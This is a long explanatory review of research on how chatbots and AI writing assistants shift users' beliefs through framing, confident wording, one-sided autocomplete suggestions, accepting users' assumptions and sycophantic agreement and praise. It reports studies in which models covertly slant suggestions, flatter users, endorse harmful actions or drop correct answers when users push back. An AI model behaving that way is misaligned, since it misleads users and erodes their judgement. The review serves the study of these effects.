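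| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

When Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of summary directly, they found no significant difference in persuasive power on any outcome, even though warnings of harm had affected all three. The evidence of a difference is clearer for product reviews. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 278 people based on Amazon's AI summaries, found that negative summaries changed opinions of products more than positive ones did. Participants said they preferred reviews by other customers, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

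A summary's position on the page had a weaker effect than the summary itself. Moving a summary from the middle of the search page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly for summaries of harms (by 0.17 standard deviations), but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue and on those who trusted AI.

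### Detail and confidence

A chatbot can also give the same answer hesitantly or with complete assurance. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested this with 304 Americans, who each judged 24 claims. Half were factual, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and half were opinions from an online debating forum. Participants rated each claim from 0 to 100, read an AI answer and then rated the claim again. They couldn't choose 50, so they had to lean one way.

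The researchers wrote each answer at three levels of confidence. Low-confidence answers used hedges such as "might", high-confidence answers used phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence answers used neither. They also varied how detailed the answers were. A detailed answer had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while a brief one had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic.

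Wu and colleagues distinguish a belief shift, meaning any movement towards the AI's position, from a belief switch, in which the person changes sides. If the AI supports a claim, someone who goes from 20 to 35 has shifted by 15 points without switching, while someone who goes from 45 to 60 has shifted by the same amount and also switched.

Hedged answers shifted beliefs by an average of 10.6 points, plain ones by 15.6 and emphatic ones by 13.2. Compared with hedged answers, plain ones also roughly doubled the odds that people switched sides, while emphatic ones had no significant effect on switching. The main analysis did not compare plain and emphatic answers with each other, so it is less certain that plain wording is more persuasive than emphatic wording.

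Detail also added about 3.7 points to the average shift and more than doubled the odds of a switch. But a detailed answer contains extra facts, so this result is partly about selection, or simply about giving people more evidence. The confidence result is a cleaner test of framing because the researchers kept the content the same.

It makes sense for users to change their views less when an adviser hedges, if the hedges reflect real doubt. In this study they didn't, because the researchers assigned them at random and the AI was right about every factual claim. The AI's influence was also often beneficial. Participants judged 63% of factual claims correctly before reading its answers and 80% afterward. In nearly 10% of cases, participants misidentified which side the AI was on, which helps explain why almost a fifth of all responses moved away from its position.

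### Suggestions that finish the user's sentence

An autocomplete tool proposes words before the user has chosen her own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested whether such suggestions could change users' opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3 with hidden instructions to favour one side.

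In a survey afterwards, 35% of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those with the favourable assistant and 26% of those with the critical one. Each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. Few participants guessed what the experiment was about, so they probably weren't changing their answers to please the researchers.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing. One group wrote unaided, and another received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and got no suggestions. *AI autocomplete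 suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing unaided.

About 30% of the people given the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. They were not a random group, but that probably doesn't explain the shift. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accept none should start further from its position.

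The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions. This is the most useful comparison for separating framing from selection, because both groups saw one-sided arguments from the same source and differed mainly in how they saw them. But it doesn't isolate the act of writing, because people with the assistant also saw arguments repeatedly, while they were looking for something to say, and in a form that fitted the sentence they had begun.

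The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-4, and had 1,097 participants. The researchers surveyed participants' opinions weeks in advance, then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The opinions of participants who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those of participants who wrote unaided did not change.

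Not all of this counts as non-deceptive influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant types "In my view" and the assistant adds that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That is partly an opinion, but it includes a legal claim that the US Supreme Court has rejected as a general rule. The researchers also chose which way to push people. The experiments are therefore evidence that suggested text can change minds, but weaker evidence that strictly accurate suggestions would change them as much.

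### Awareness and warnings

Most participants did not notice the slant. According to Science News, roughly three quarters of those given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The question was poorly worded, because someone who found the suggestions reasonable but not balanced had no good way to answer. But most people also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Participants were less likely to notice the bias when it matched their own view. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of people whose view the assistant supported disagreed that it was balanced, compared with 30% of those it contradicted.

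The researchers expected that telling people about the bias would protect them. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before they wrote and told others immediately afterward. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Neither group's views shifted less than those of participants who weren't told about the bias.

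This result is less hopeful than that of Chandra and colleagues' simulations, in which a warned user was harder to mislead. Trusting the assistant less may not help someone who has already turned its suggestions into her own argument. The result also complicates the idea that manipulation is hidden influence, because the influence was just as strong after the researchers disclosed it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning must appear beside each suggestion to have any effect.

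### How suggested text might change an opinion

Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. A person who has written something she doesn't quite believe may feel uncomfortable and adjust her opinion to match, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. She may infer her opinion from what she has written, much as an observer would. Or one side's arguments may come to mind more easily when she answers the survey. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The third fits most easily with the shift in opinion among people who accepted no suggestions, although they may still have written a more one-sided essay in their own words.

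In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, when a writer is working out what to say next. One participant said of that moment, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

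Writers then tended to ask whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than asking what they would have said without it. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". This is an example of emphasis framing, because the participant disputed none of the points but ended up with a different essay. Participants still felt in control because they could always delete the text.

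Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that a person would write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text copied from the assistant. The correlation may overstate the assistant's influence, because someone already writing about bullying will see more suggestions about bullying.

In the 2023 data, the essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and by about the same amount throughout. This also counts against the explanation that the assistant gradually won people over with good arguments, since the essays should then have drifted towards its side as they went on.

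These experiments don't show how long the change lasts. In the second experiment, the researchers asked for people's opinions weeks beforehand so they could measure how far each person moved, but they took the final measurement soon after the writing task. The effect could fade by the next day, or it could build up in someone who uses the same assistant every day. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. For an assistant to do that, the shift would have to last until polling day and change how people vote, and the researchers tested neither.

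### Assistants without a deliberate slant

Commercial writing assistants don't usually have instructions to argue for one side, but they can still change how an opinion comes across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating of the issue, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the person could edit the AI's version. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had written.

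When AI had helped with the writing, readers rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers as 7.8 points more confident. The distortion shrank but did not disappear when the model worked from the person's full paragraph. All three models shifted perceptions in much the same direction.

Writers could have corrected this, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Yet most said they would object to AI making their politics seem more extreme. In a second study with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them a notice that AI tends to do this. The notice had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it to their own.

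This misleads readers slightly about what the writer thinks. If many people write this way, an online discussion could look more divided than its participants are. The ratings don't show whether the writers' own opinions changed. If people infer their views from what they have written, a writer who adopts a more confident paragraph might become more confident too, but that would need a separate test.

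### Answering inside the user's description

Sometimes the user supplies the frame and the chatbot works within it. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term "accepting framing" for cases where the chatbot adopts an assumption in the question that it should have challenged. They treat it as one of several ways a chatbot protects a user's self-image.

In one of their examples, a person asks how to become more fearless on a longboard after a couple of bad falls and a near miss with a car. The question assumes that the fear is the problem. GPT-4o replied that becoming more fearless was a matter of rebuilding confidence and retraining the mind, and offered some strategies. A human who answered the same question said the person sounded normal and healthy, and that fear was a valuable friend. GPT-4o's strategies may all have been sound, and it never said the fear was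 irrational. But the person could easily come away believing that it was, because the reply treated the fear as something to overcome.

The same thing could happen in the flu-shot example. If the user asks how to tell her doctor that she is skipping the shot, a chatbot can give her excellent advice on being polite and firm without discussing whether she should skip it. That may make her decision feel settled.

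Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark called ELEPHANT to measure how often models accept a user's framing, among other behaviours. They gave eight models 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered, on topics such as relationships and loneliness. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply accepted the user's framing. To check its judgements, three people labelled 150 replies for each behaviour, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority more than 83% of the time. On average, the models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, and humans did so in 60%.

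People also accept the frame of a question, and doing so is often right. Someone who asks how to make friends in a new city doesn't need to be told about the benefits of being alone. The 30-point gap between models and people is therefore more informative than the models' 90% rate. ELEPHANT scores only the reply, so it doesn't measure whether the longboarder went back to riding on the road.

The eight models date from early 2025 or before, but Ye and colleagues note that GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less sycophantic, was still substantially sycophantic on this benchmark. Researchers have since added 3,777 statements that contain questionable assumptions, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores replies to those statements on framing alone.

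A newer benchmark paper, *FIGS* (2026), questions whether the framing score measures what it should. The paper ran ELEPHANT's scorers on replies from the more recent GPT-5.6-Luna. In one test, the framing score distinguished between two replies when the emotional validation score flagged both. But when the paper varied the style of delivery, the framing score was high for correct replies as well as flattering ones. Part of the difficulty may be that a good reply can, for example, tell the longboarder that the fear is reasonable and then explain how to practise somewhere without cars. A judge who can answer only yes or no has to decide which part counts.

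## Reinforcement through agreement and praise

A chatbot can reinforce a belief through agreement and praise alone, without selecting any facts to support it. Suppose a user mentions her doubts about the flu shot, and the chatbot replies that she is right to trust her instincts and that few people think about these things so carefully. She has learned nothing about the vaccine, but she may come away more convinced that it is dangerous.

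An adviser's agreement is evidence that a user is right only if the adviser would have been less likely to agree had the user been wrong. If a chatbot agrees with nine out of ten users who worry that a shot is dangerous, whether or not it is, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a Bayesian reasoner would ignore it. A patient is sensible to become more confident when a doctor who often contradicts her patients agrees with him. Hearing the same adviser agree again adds no evidence unless the adviser has learned something in between. Even so, people tend to find a statement more believable after hearing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

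Chatbots rarely agree without giving reasons, so reinforcement and selection usually occur together. Experiments have to separate the two to find out which one changed a user's mind.

### What researchers mean by sycophancy

A model's sycophantic behavior does not always reinforce a user's beliefs. The user may see through the flattery, for instance.

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy from 2023 to 2026 and sorted the behaviours along two dimensions. A model can favour the user's position (a claim or opinion) or the user as a person, and it can do either explicitly or implicitly, through tone, framing and omission. This table illustrates their categories with examples about the flu shot and shows how many papers covered each category. Some papers covered several.

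| What the model favours | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that can be checked | Agrees that the shot gives people flu (44) | Carries on without correcting her when she says so (11) |
| An opinion or preference | Agrees that refusing the shot is right for her (30) | Offers only arguments for refusing (16) |
| Her abilities or character | Calls her an unusually careful thinker (12) | Holds her reasoning to a lower standard (1) |
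| Her feelings | Says her anger at her doctor is justified (11) | Leaves out a correction that might upset her (5) |

The explicit behaviours are mostly reinforcement in the sense used here, though offering only arguments for refusing is selection. The best-studied behaviour is agreeing with a checkable error. It is also the easiest to score, which may be a bigger reason for the attention it gets than its importance.

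Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The experts gave the highest rating to switching from a correct answer to an incorrect one when the user objects. Behaviours that favoured the user's position had similar average ratings whether they were explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). Behaviours that favoured the user as a person averaged 1.15 when explicit but only 0.14 when implicit. This suggests that most experts recognise unwarranted praise as sycophancy, but many don't apply the word to subtler ways of sparing someone's feelings.

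Individual experts also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 means perfect reliability, the average of all 106 experts' ratings scored 0.96, but a single expert's ratings scored only 0.18. They agreed much more on whether sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, with 94.3% saying it is. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 47 of the 106 had written one of the reviewed papers, and people seldom study a problem they consider trivial.

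This disagreement affects how models score. The SycEval benchmark tests whether a model gives in when a user disputes its factual answer, and ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Both rankings can be right, because a model may abandon a correct date when a user objects and still tell that user he was rude to his sister. Gemini is also a family of models, so the two benchmarks may have tested different ones.

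Agreement and praise seem to be separate inside the models. Ye and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and others, who found that researchers can increase or reduce either one without changing the other. Training a model to defend its factual claims may therefore leave its flattery unchanged.

### Eleven models compared with human advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the best-known evidence on approval of the person in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They measured the "action endorsement rate" of 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. This rate is the share of replies that affirm what the user did or plans to do, among those that either explicitly affirm it or decline to.

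The researchers first used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. The human answers affirmed the user 39% of the time. According to the abstract, the models did so "49% more often than humans", which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes as 49 percent more likely. On that reading, the models would have affirmed users about 58% of the time.

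But the number is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% human baseline. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, cites a Korean newspaper's figures for the most approving model, Meta's Llama, which affirmed users 94% of the time, 55 points above the human average. The average model therefore affirmed users in nearly 90% of cases, more than twice as often as people did. (The abstract gives the difference as 49 and the main text as 48.)

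The human baseline may be somewhat strict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, took the human answers from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who were writing to strangers and might have been kinder to a friend. The rate also leaves out replies that took no clear side. For the median model, only 885 of the replies to the 3,027 requests took a clear side, so a typical model explicitly endorsed the user in roughly a quarter of all its replies. According to the preprint, the finding also holds when implicit approval is included.

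The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of the selected posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The third test used 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the actions in 47% of cases on average.

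We can use the 51% figure to estimate how strongly a chatbot's approval should count as evidence that a poster was in the right. Suppose a model sides with 90% of the posters voters would judge to be in the right (an invented figure) and 51% of those they would judge to be in the wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so the model's approval should raise an undecided poster's confidence that he was in the right from 50% to 64%. If a friend sided with 90% of posters in the right and 10% of those in the wrong, the ratio would be 9, and her approval should raise his confidence to 90%. A poster who trusts the chatbot as much as he would trust that friend will be much too confident that he was in the right.

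### Approval and the willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit voters had blamed in one of four conflicts, then read a reply that either approved of that person's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot had instructions either to approve or to disapprove, and the approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

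The table shows the difference between participants who met approval and those who met criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
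| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. They were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people knew more about their own conflicts and already had opinions about them. Neither the warmth of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to either outcome, although participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it.

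In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This analysis was exploratory, but writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating.

Participants nevertheless preferred the approving chatbot. After the live chat, they rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed them. In the second experiment, approval had more effect on people who thought its source was objective.

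Two features of the design limit what the results show. The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies for approval. The measured effect is therefore the difference between approval and criticism, and criticism could account for most of it. In the live chat, nobody established who had been right, so a participant who left more convinced may have been more wrong, or may have stopped blaming herself for something that wasn't her fault. The imagined conflicts provide better evidence of distorted judgement, if one accepts the voters' verdict.

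It is also unclear how much of this was due to reinforcement. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and this omission, a form of selection, may have contributed.

### Separating praise from one-sided facts

Steve Rathje and colleagues separated the two directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants rated their attitude on a political topic and how certain they were of it, talked briefly with a chatbot, and then gave both ratings again. Hedrih (2026) describes each experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

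In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. One group had a chatbot instructed to validate their views on gun control, a second had one that questioned those views, and a third had the default chatbot. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Talking to the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to the disagreeable ones made them less so. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also became more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

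The third experiment, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. One sycophantic chatbot supplied facts on the user's side, and another validated the user without giving any facts. The disagreeable chatbots came in two matching versions. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, and validation for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

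So people noticed and liked one part of sycophancy, but a different part did most to change their political views. A user who guards against flattery may miss what influences her more. The result fits the number-sequence puzzle, in which praise did not make people worse at finding the rule. It also fits a study by Sun and Wang, summarised by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which people trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with them about self-driving cars without flattering them, but their attitudes to the cars hardly changed.

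Validation could still matter indirectly if people return to a chatbot because they enjoy being validated, and hear more one-sided facts each time. It may also affect people's beliefs about themselves more than their other beliefs, because praise is the main thing a chatbot can offer there. Someone who is told that her argument was brilliant has a reason, though a poor one, to think she is clever.

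Accounts of the effects on political attitudes differ slightly. According to the abstract, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones made them less so. Conlon and Schwardmann write that chatbots instructed to behave in these ways shifted attitudes only sometimes. They add that the default models had no effect, which matters because most people use chatbots without telling them to be sycophantic.

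### Flattering advice that moved people the other way

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default chatbot mostly raised arguments for what users were already inclined to do, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Compared with similar people who had no conversation, those who leaned towards a higher number, such as sharing more money with a stranger, ended up 0.11 standard deviations lower, while those who leaned towards a lower number ended up 0.10 higher.

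The chatbot favoured users' side and also flattered them. In all 30 tasks, it was on average more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical. This did not move users further in the direction they already leaned.

Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision, both in tasks with a correct answer and in matters of taste, but not more confident that the right choice lay on the side they had first leaned towards. A study that had measured only the first kind of confidence could easily have reported it as reinforcement. Some of the extra confidence was deserved, because errors in tasks with a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

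Conlon and Schwardmann think people changed their minds because they learned something. Users who leaned in opposite directions converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, and less when it agreed or flattered more. The length of the conversation and the number of questions the chatbot asked made no difference, so people were probably not just using the time to think. Compliments also did not appear to make criticism easier to accept. But these are correlations within the experiment, and a user who argues well for her first idea may both win the chatbot's agreement and be less likely to change her mind.

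The chatbot's instructions said it was taking part in a study and should keep its answers short, which could have made it behave unusually well. The researchers removed each of these instructions in turn and regenerated its opening replies. The share of supporting arguments stayed between 62% and 65%.

A more serious objection is that some tasks, such as deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, had no bearing on participants' self-respect. The researchers found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, which counts against the idea that sycophancy distorts all moral or subjective decisions. But the moral tasks involved decisions such as whether to share money with a stranger or support an economic policy, and participants never had to judge whether they had treated a friend badly.

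### Chatbots that weaken false beliefs

If facts from a chatbot can entrench a belief, other facts should be able to weaken it. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

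In *Just the facts*, the same researchers later looked for the cause of the effect. It largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without facts or evidence. This matches the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, though the two teams were pushing beliefs in opposite directions.

More recent experiments suggest that chatbots can correct people without being told to argue with them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, people made smaller errors with a default chatbot that was sycophantic at the time. The disagreeable chatbots in the political experiments are weaker evidence of correction, because someone who becomes less certain about gun control has not necessarily become more accurate.

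A chatbot can correct a user only if it keeps its answer when she objects. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on questions that invite common misconceptions. After the model answered, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. Under this pressure, the model's accuracy was 59.6% by default, 81.9% when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when it was instructed to agree.

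*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study of seven models in which a user kept repeating the same false statement, for example that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the statement. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it. The affirmation rates are much lower than the drop in accuracy that Naveed and Fain found, perhaps because geometry leaves less room for doubt than popular misconceptions do.

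Costello and colleagues instructed their chatbot to disagree with participants. Someone who argues for the same theory to an ordinary chatbot may get less resistance.

### What could reconcile the results

Two further experiments help explain why approval seems to have a strong effect in some studies and a weak one in others. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth had no chatbot. Each participant with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, the researchers stripped validating language from the model's replies in a second step.

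Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person talked to a default chatbot, an "objective" one or one of two sycophantic ones.

| Study | Sycophantic chatbot | Compared with | Exposure | Effect on beliefs or choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Instructed | Critical replies | One reply, or eight turns | More convinced of being in the right |
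| Rathje and colleagues | Instructed | Talk about pets, and other chatbots | One short conversation | More extreme and more certain |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | No conversation | About three minutes per decision | Choices moved away from first leaning |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Instructed | No conversation | About three minutes per decision | No significant change |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Instructed | Neutral and challenging chatbots | 12 conversations in three weeks | More certain than with the challenging chatbot, but not than with the neutral one |
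| Naveed and Fain | Instructed | Default and objective chatbots | Up to seven turns per topic | No significant difference in how often opinions changed |

The clearest pattern is that default chatbots entrenched people less than chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. The default chatbots had no effect on political attitudes, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the extra sycophancy cancelled the shift that the default chatbot produced. Such instructions do not explain the findings on interpersonal conflict, because the approving chatbot in that research endorsed users at rates typical of commercial models. A default chatbot may be moderately balanced about savings but very one-sided about quarrels.

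**Comparison group.** The measured effect of approval depends on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical study, people rate how much they were in the right at 5.0 out of 7 after approval, 4.8 after a neutral reply and 4.0 after criticism. Comparing approval with criticism gives an effect of a full point, although approval raises the rating by only 0.2 over a neutral reply. The three-week study found a similar pattern for certainty. Naveed and Fain's participants were also more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective chatbot than after talking to the default one.

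Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a separate study of interpersonal conflict with 1,099 people. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This suggests that much of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured came from criticism making people reconsider. But if people hear neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, then the neutral chatbot may have been reinforcing people too. Comparing both groups with people who had no conversation would help to settle this.

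For a user deciding whether to consult a chatbot, the right comparison depends on what she would otherwise do. If she would have asked a blunt friend, the chatbot's approval replaces the friend's criticism, and the larger estimate is closer to what she loses. If she would have asked nobody, the chatbot should be compared with no conversation.

The effect of a chatbot's advice may depend on the kind of question. A chatbot has information about tax or investment that most users lack, so even slanted advice can teach them something. When a user asks about a quarrel with a sister, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it can't report, for example, that she was in tears. It can raise general considerations, such as how a remark might have sounded to her, but a sycophantic chatbot tends to leave these out. This difference would explain why advice improved people's decisions in one set of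 experiments and hardened their positions in another. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds of question.

Political questions fall somewhere in between. There are many facts to learn, but a chatbot can find true ones that support either side, and many people already feel strongly. Naveed and Fain's study also had only about 50 people per chatbot, so it could have missed a modest change in opinion.

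**Length of exchange.** The three-week study gives little support to the idea that reinforcement builds up over time and that short conversations therefore understate its effect. Participants' certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the sessions, and at the end those with the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely than those with the neutral one to consider themselves better than the average person. This differs from what Rathje and colleagues found after a single conversation, and the choice of comparison group may again be the reason.

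However, the chatbot in that study kept no memory between conversations. A commercial chatbot may remember that a user distrusts her doctor and bring it up weeks later. A model may also become more likely to agree with a user during a long argument. Ye and colleagues cite data from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. These figures don't show that the pushback caused the sycophancy, since people may argue most about the subjects on which Claude is most likely to flatter them.

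Users did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster among those with the sycophantic version. They became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. If users stop raising a subject with friends who would have disagreed, a chatbot might therefore help a mistaken belief persist without making anyone more certain of it.

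## Beliefs that are consistent but detached from reality

Weeks of conversation with a chatbot can leave a user with a set of mistaken beliefs that support one another. If she doubts one, the others give her reasons to keep it. A detached belief system is a set of mutually supporting beliefs that outside evidence no longer corrects. It may contain no contradictions, and some of its beliefs may be true.

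### Why coherence is not truth

People tend to trust a consistent story, and some philosophers have based a theory of knowledge on this idea. According to coherentism, a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. On the rival view, foundationalism, some beliefs have support from outside other beliefs, such as from the senses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates coherence with three claims about a man named John: he was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum of money the next day. None of these follows logically from the other two, but each is more likely if the others are true. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defined coherence as mutual support of this kind. Laurence BonJour's 1985 account uses several criteria, including that beliefs are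 more coherent if they have many strong connections to each other and less coherent if they leave anomalies unexplained.

These criteria concern only how beliefs relate to each other. The isolation objection is that a set of beliefs could therefore meet them all without any connection to the world. A related objection is that a second set of beliefs could be just as coherent and contradict the first. For example, the facts about John also fit together if he lives near the scene, owns a common gun and has just sold his car. Most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as the belief that it is raining, formed by looking out of the window.

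Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing but less probable. If a story has ten parts, and each is 80% likely given the parts before it, the chance that the whole story is true is about 11%.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Coherentists often compare beliefs to witnesses in court, whose testimony can be persuasive together even if no single witness is. Suppose ten witnesses say that a car was speeding, each is right 60% of the time, and the odds were even beforehand. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. If the reports are independent, multiplying the ten ratios gives odds of about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the witnesses would agree with anything the questioner suggested, each report has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 50%. If one witness saw the car and the other nine are repeating what she told them, the probability is 60%.

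Agreement among witnesses is strong evidence only if they are independent, meaning that their errors have no common source. Unanimity can even be a sign that they are not independent, because ten independent witnesses who are each right 60% of the time would all give the same answer less than 1% of the time.

Agreement among witnesses is evidence only if each of them is also somewhat reliable. BonJour thought that agreement could justify a belief even if no single report had any credibility. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* discusses a crime with ten suspects, one of whom is Smith, so the initial chance that he did it is 10%. If witnesses pick names at random, the chance stays at 10% however many of them name Smith. But suppose each witness names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. One witness who names Smith then raises the chance to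 20%, two raise it to 36% and three to 56%.

*What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) starts from the common situation in which people have several doubtful sources and can judge them by little except how well their reports fit together. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann later proved that, even when such sources are independent and partly reliable, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is, other things being equal, more likely to be true.

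A chatbot that agrees with a user on Monday and again on Thursday is still only one source. Consulting a second chatbot helps less than it seems to if the user gives it the same one-sided account, or if both systems learned from similar text and similar ratings. A friend who has read only the screenshots the user sent is not an independent source either.

### The loop, turn by turn

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe how a chatbot and a user can strengthen each other's claims, a process they call bidirectional belief amplification. The chatbot validates a belief, the user states it more firmly, and that firmer statement becomes part of the context for the chatbot's next answer.

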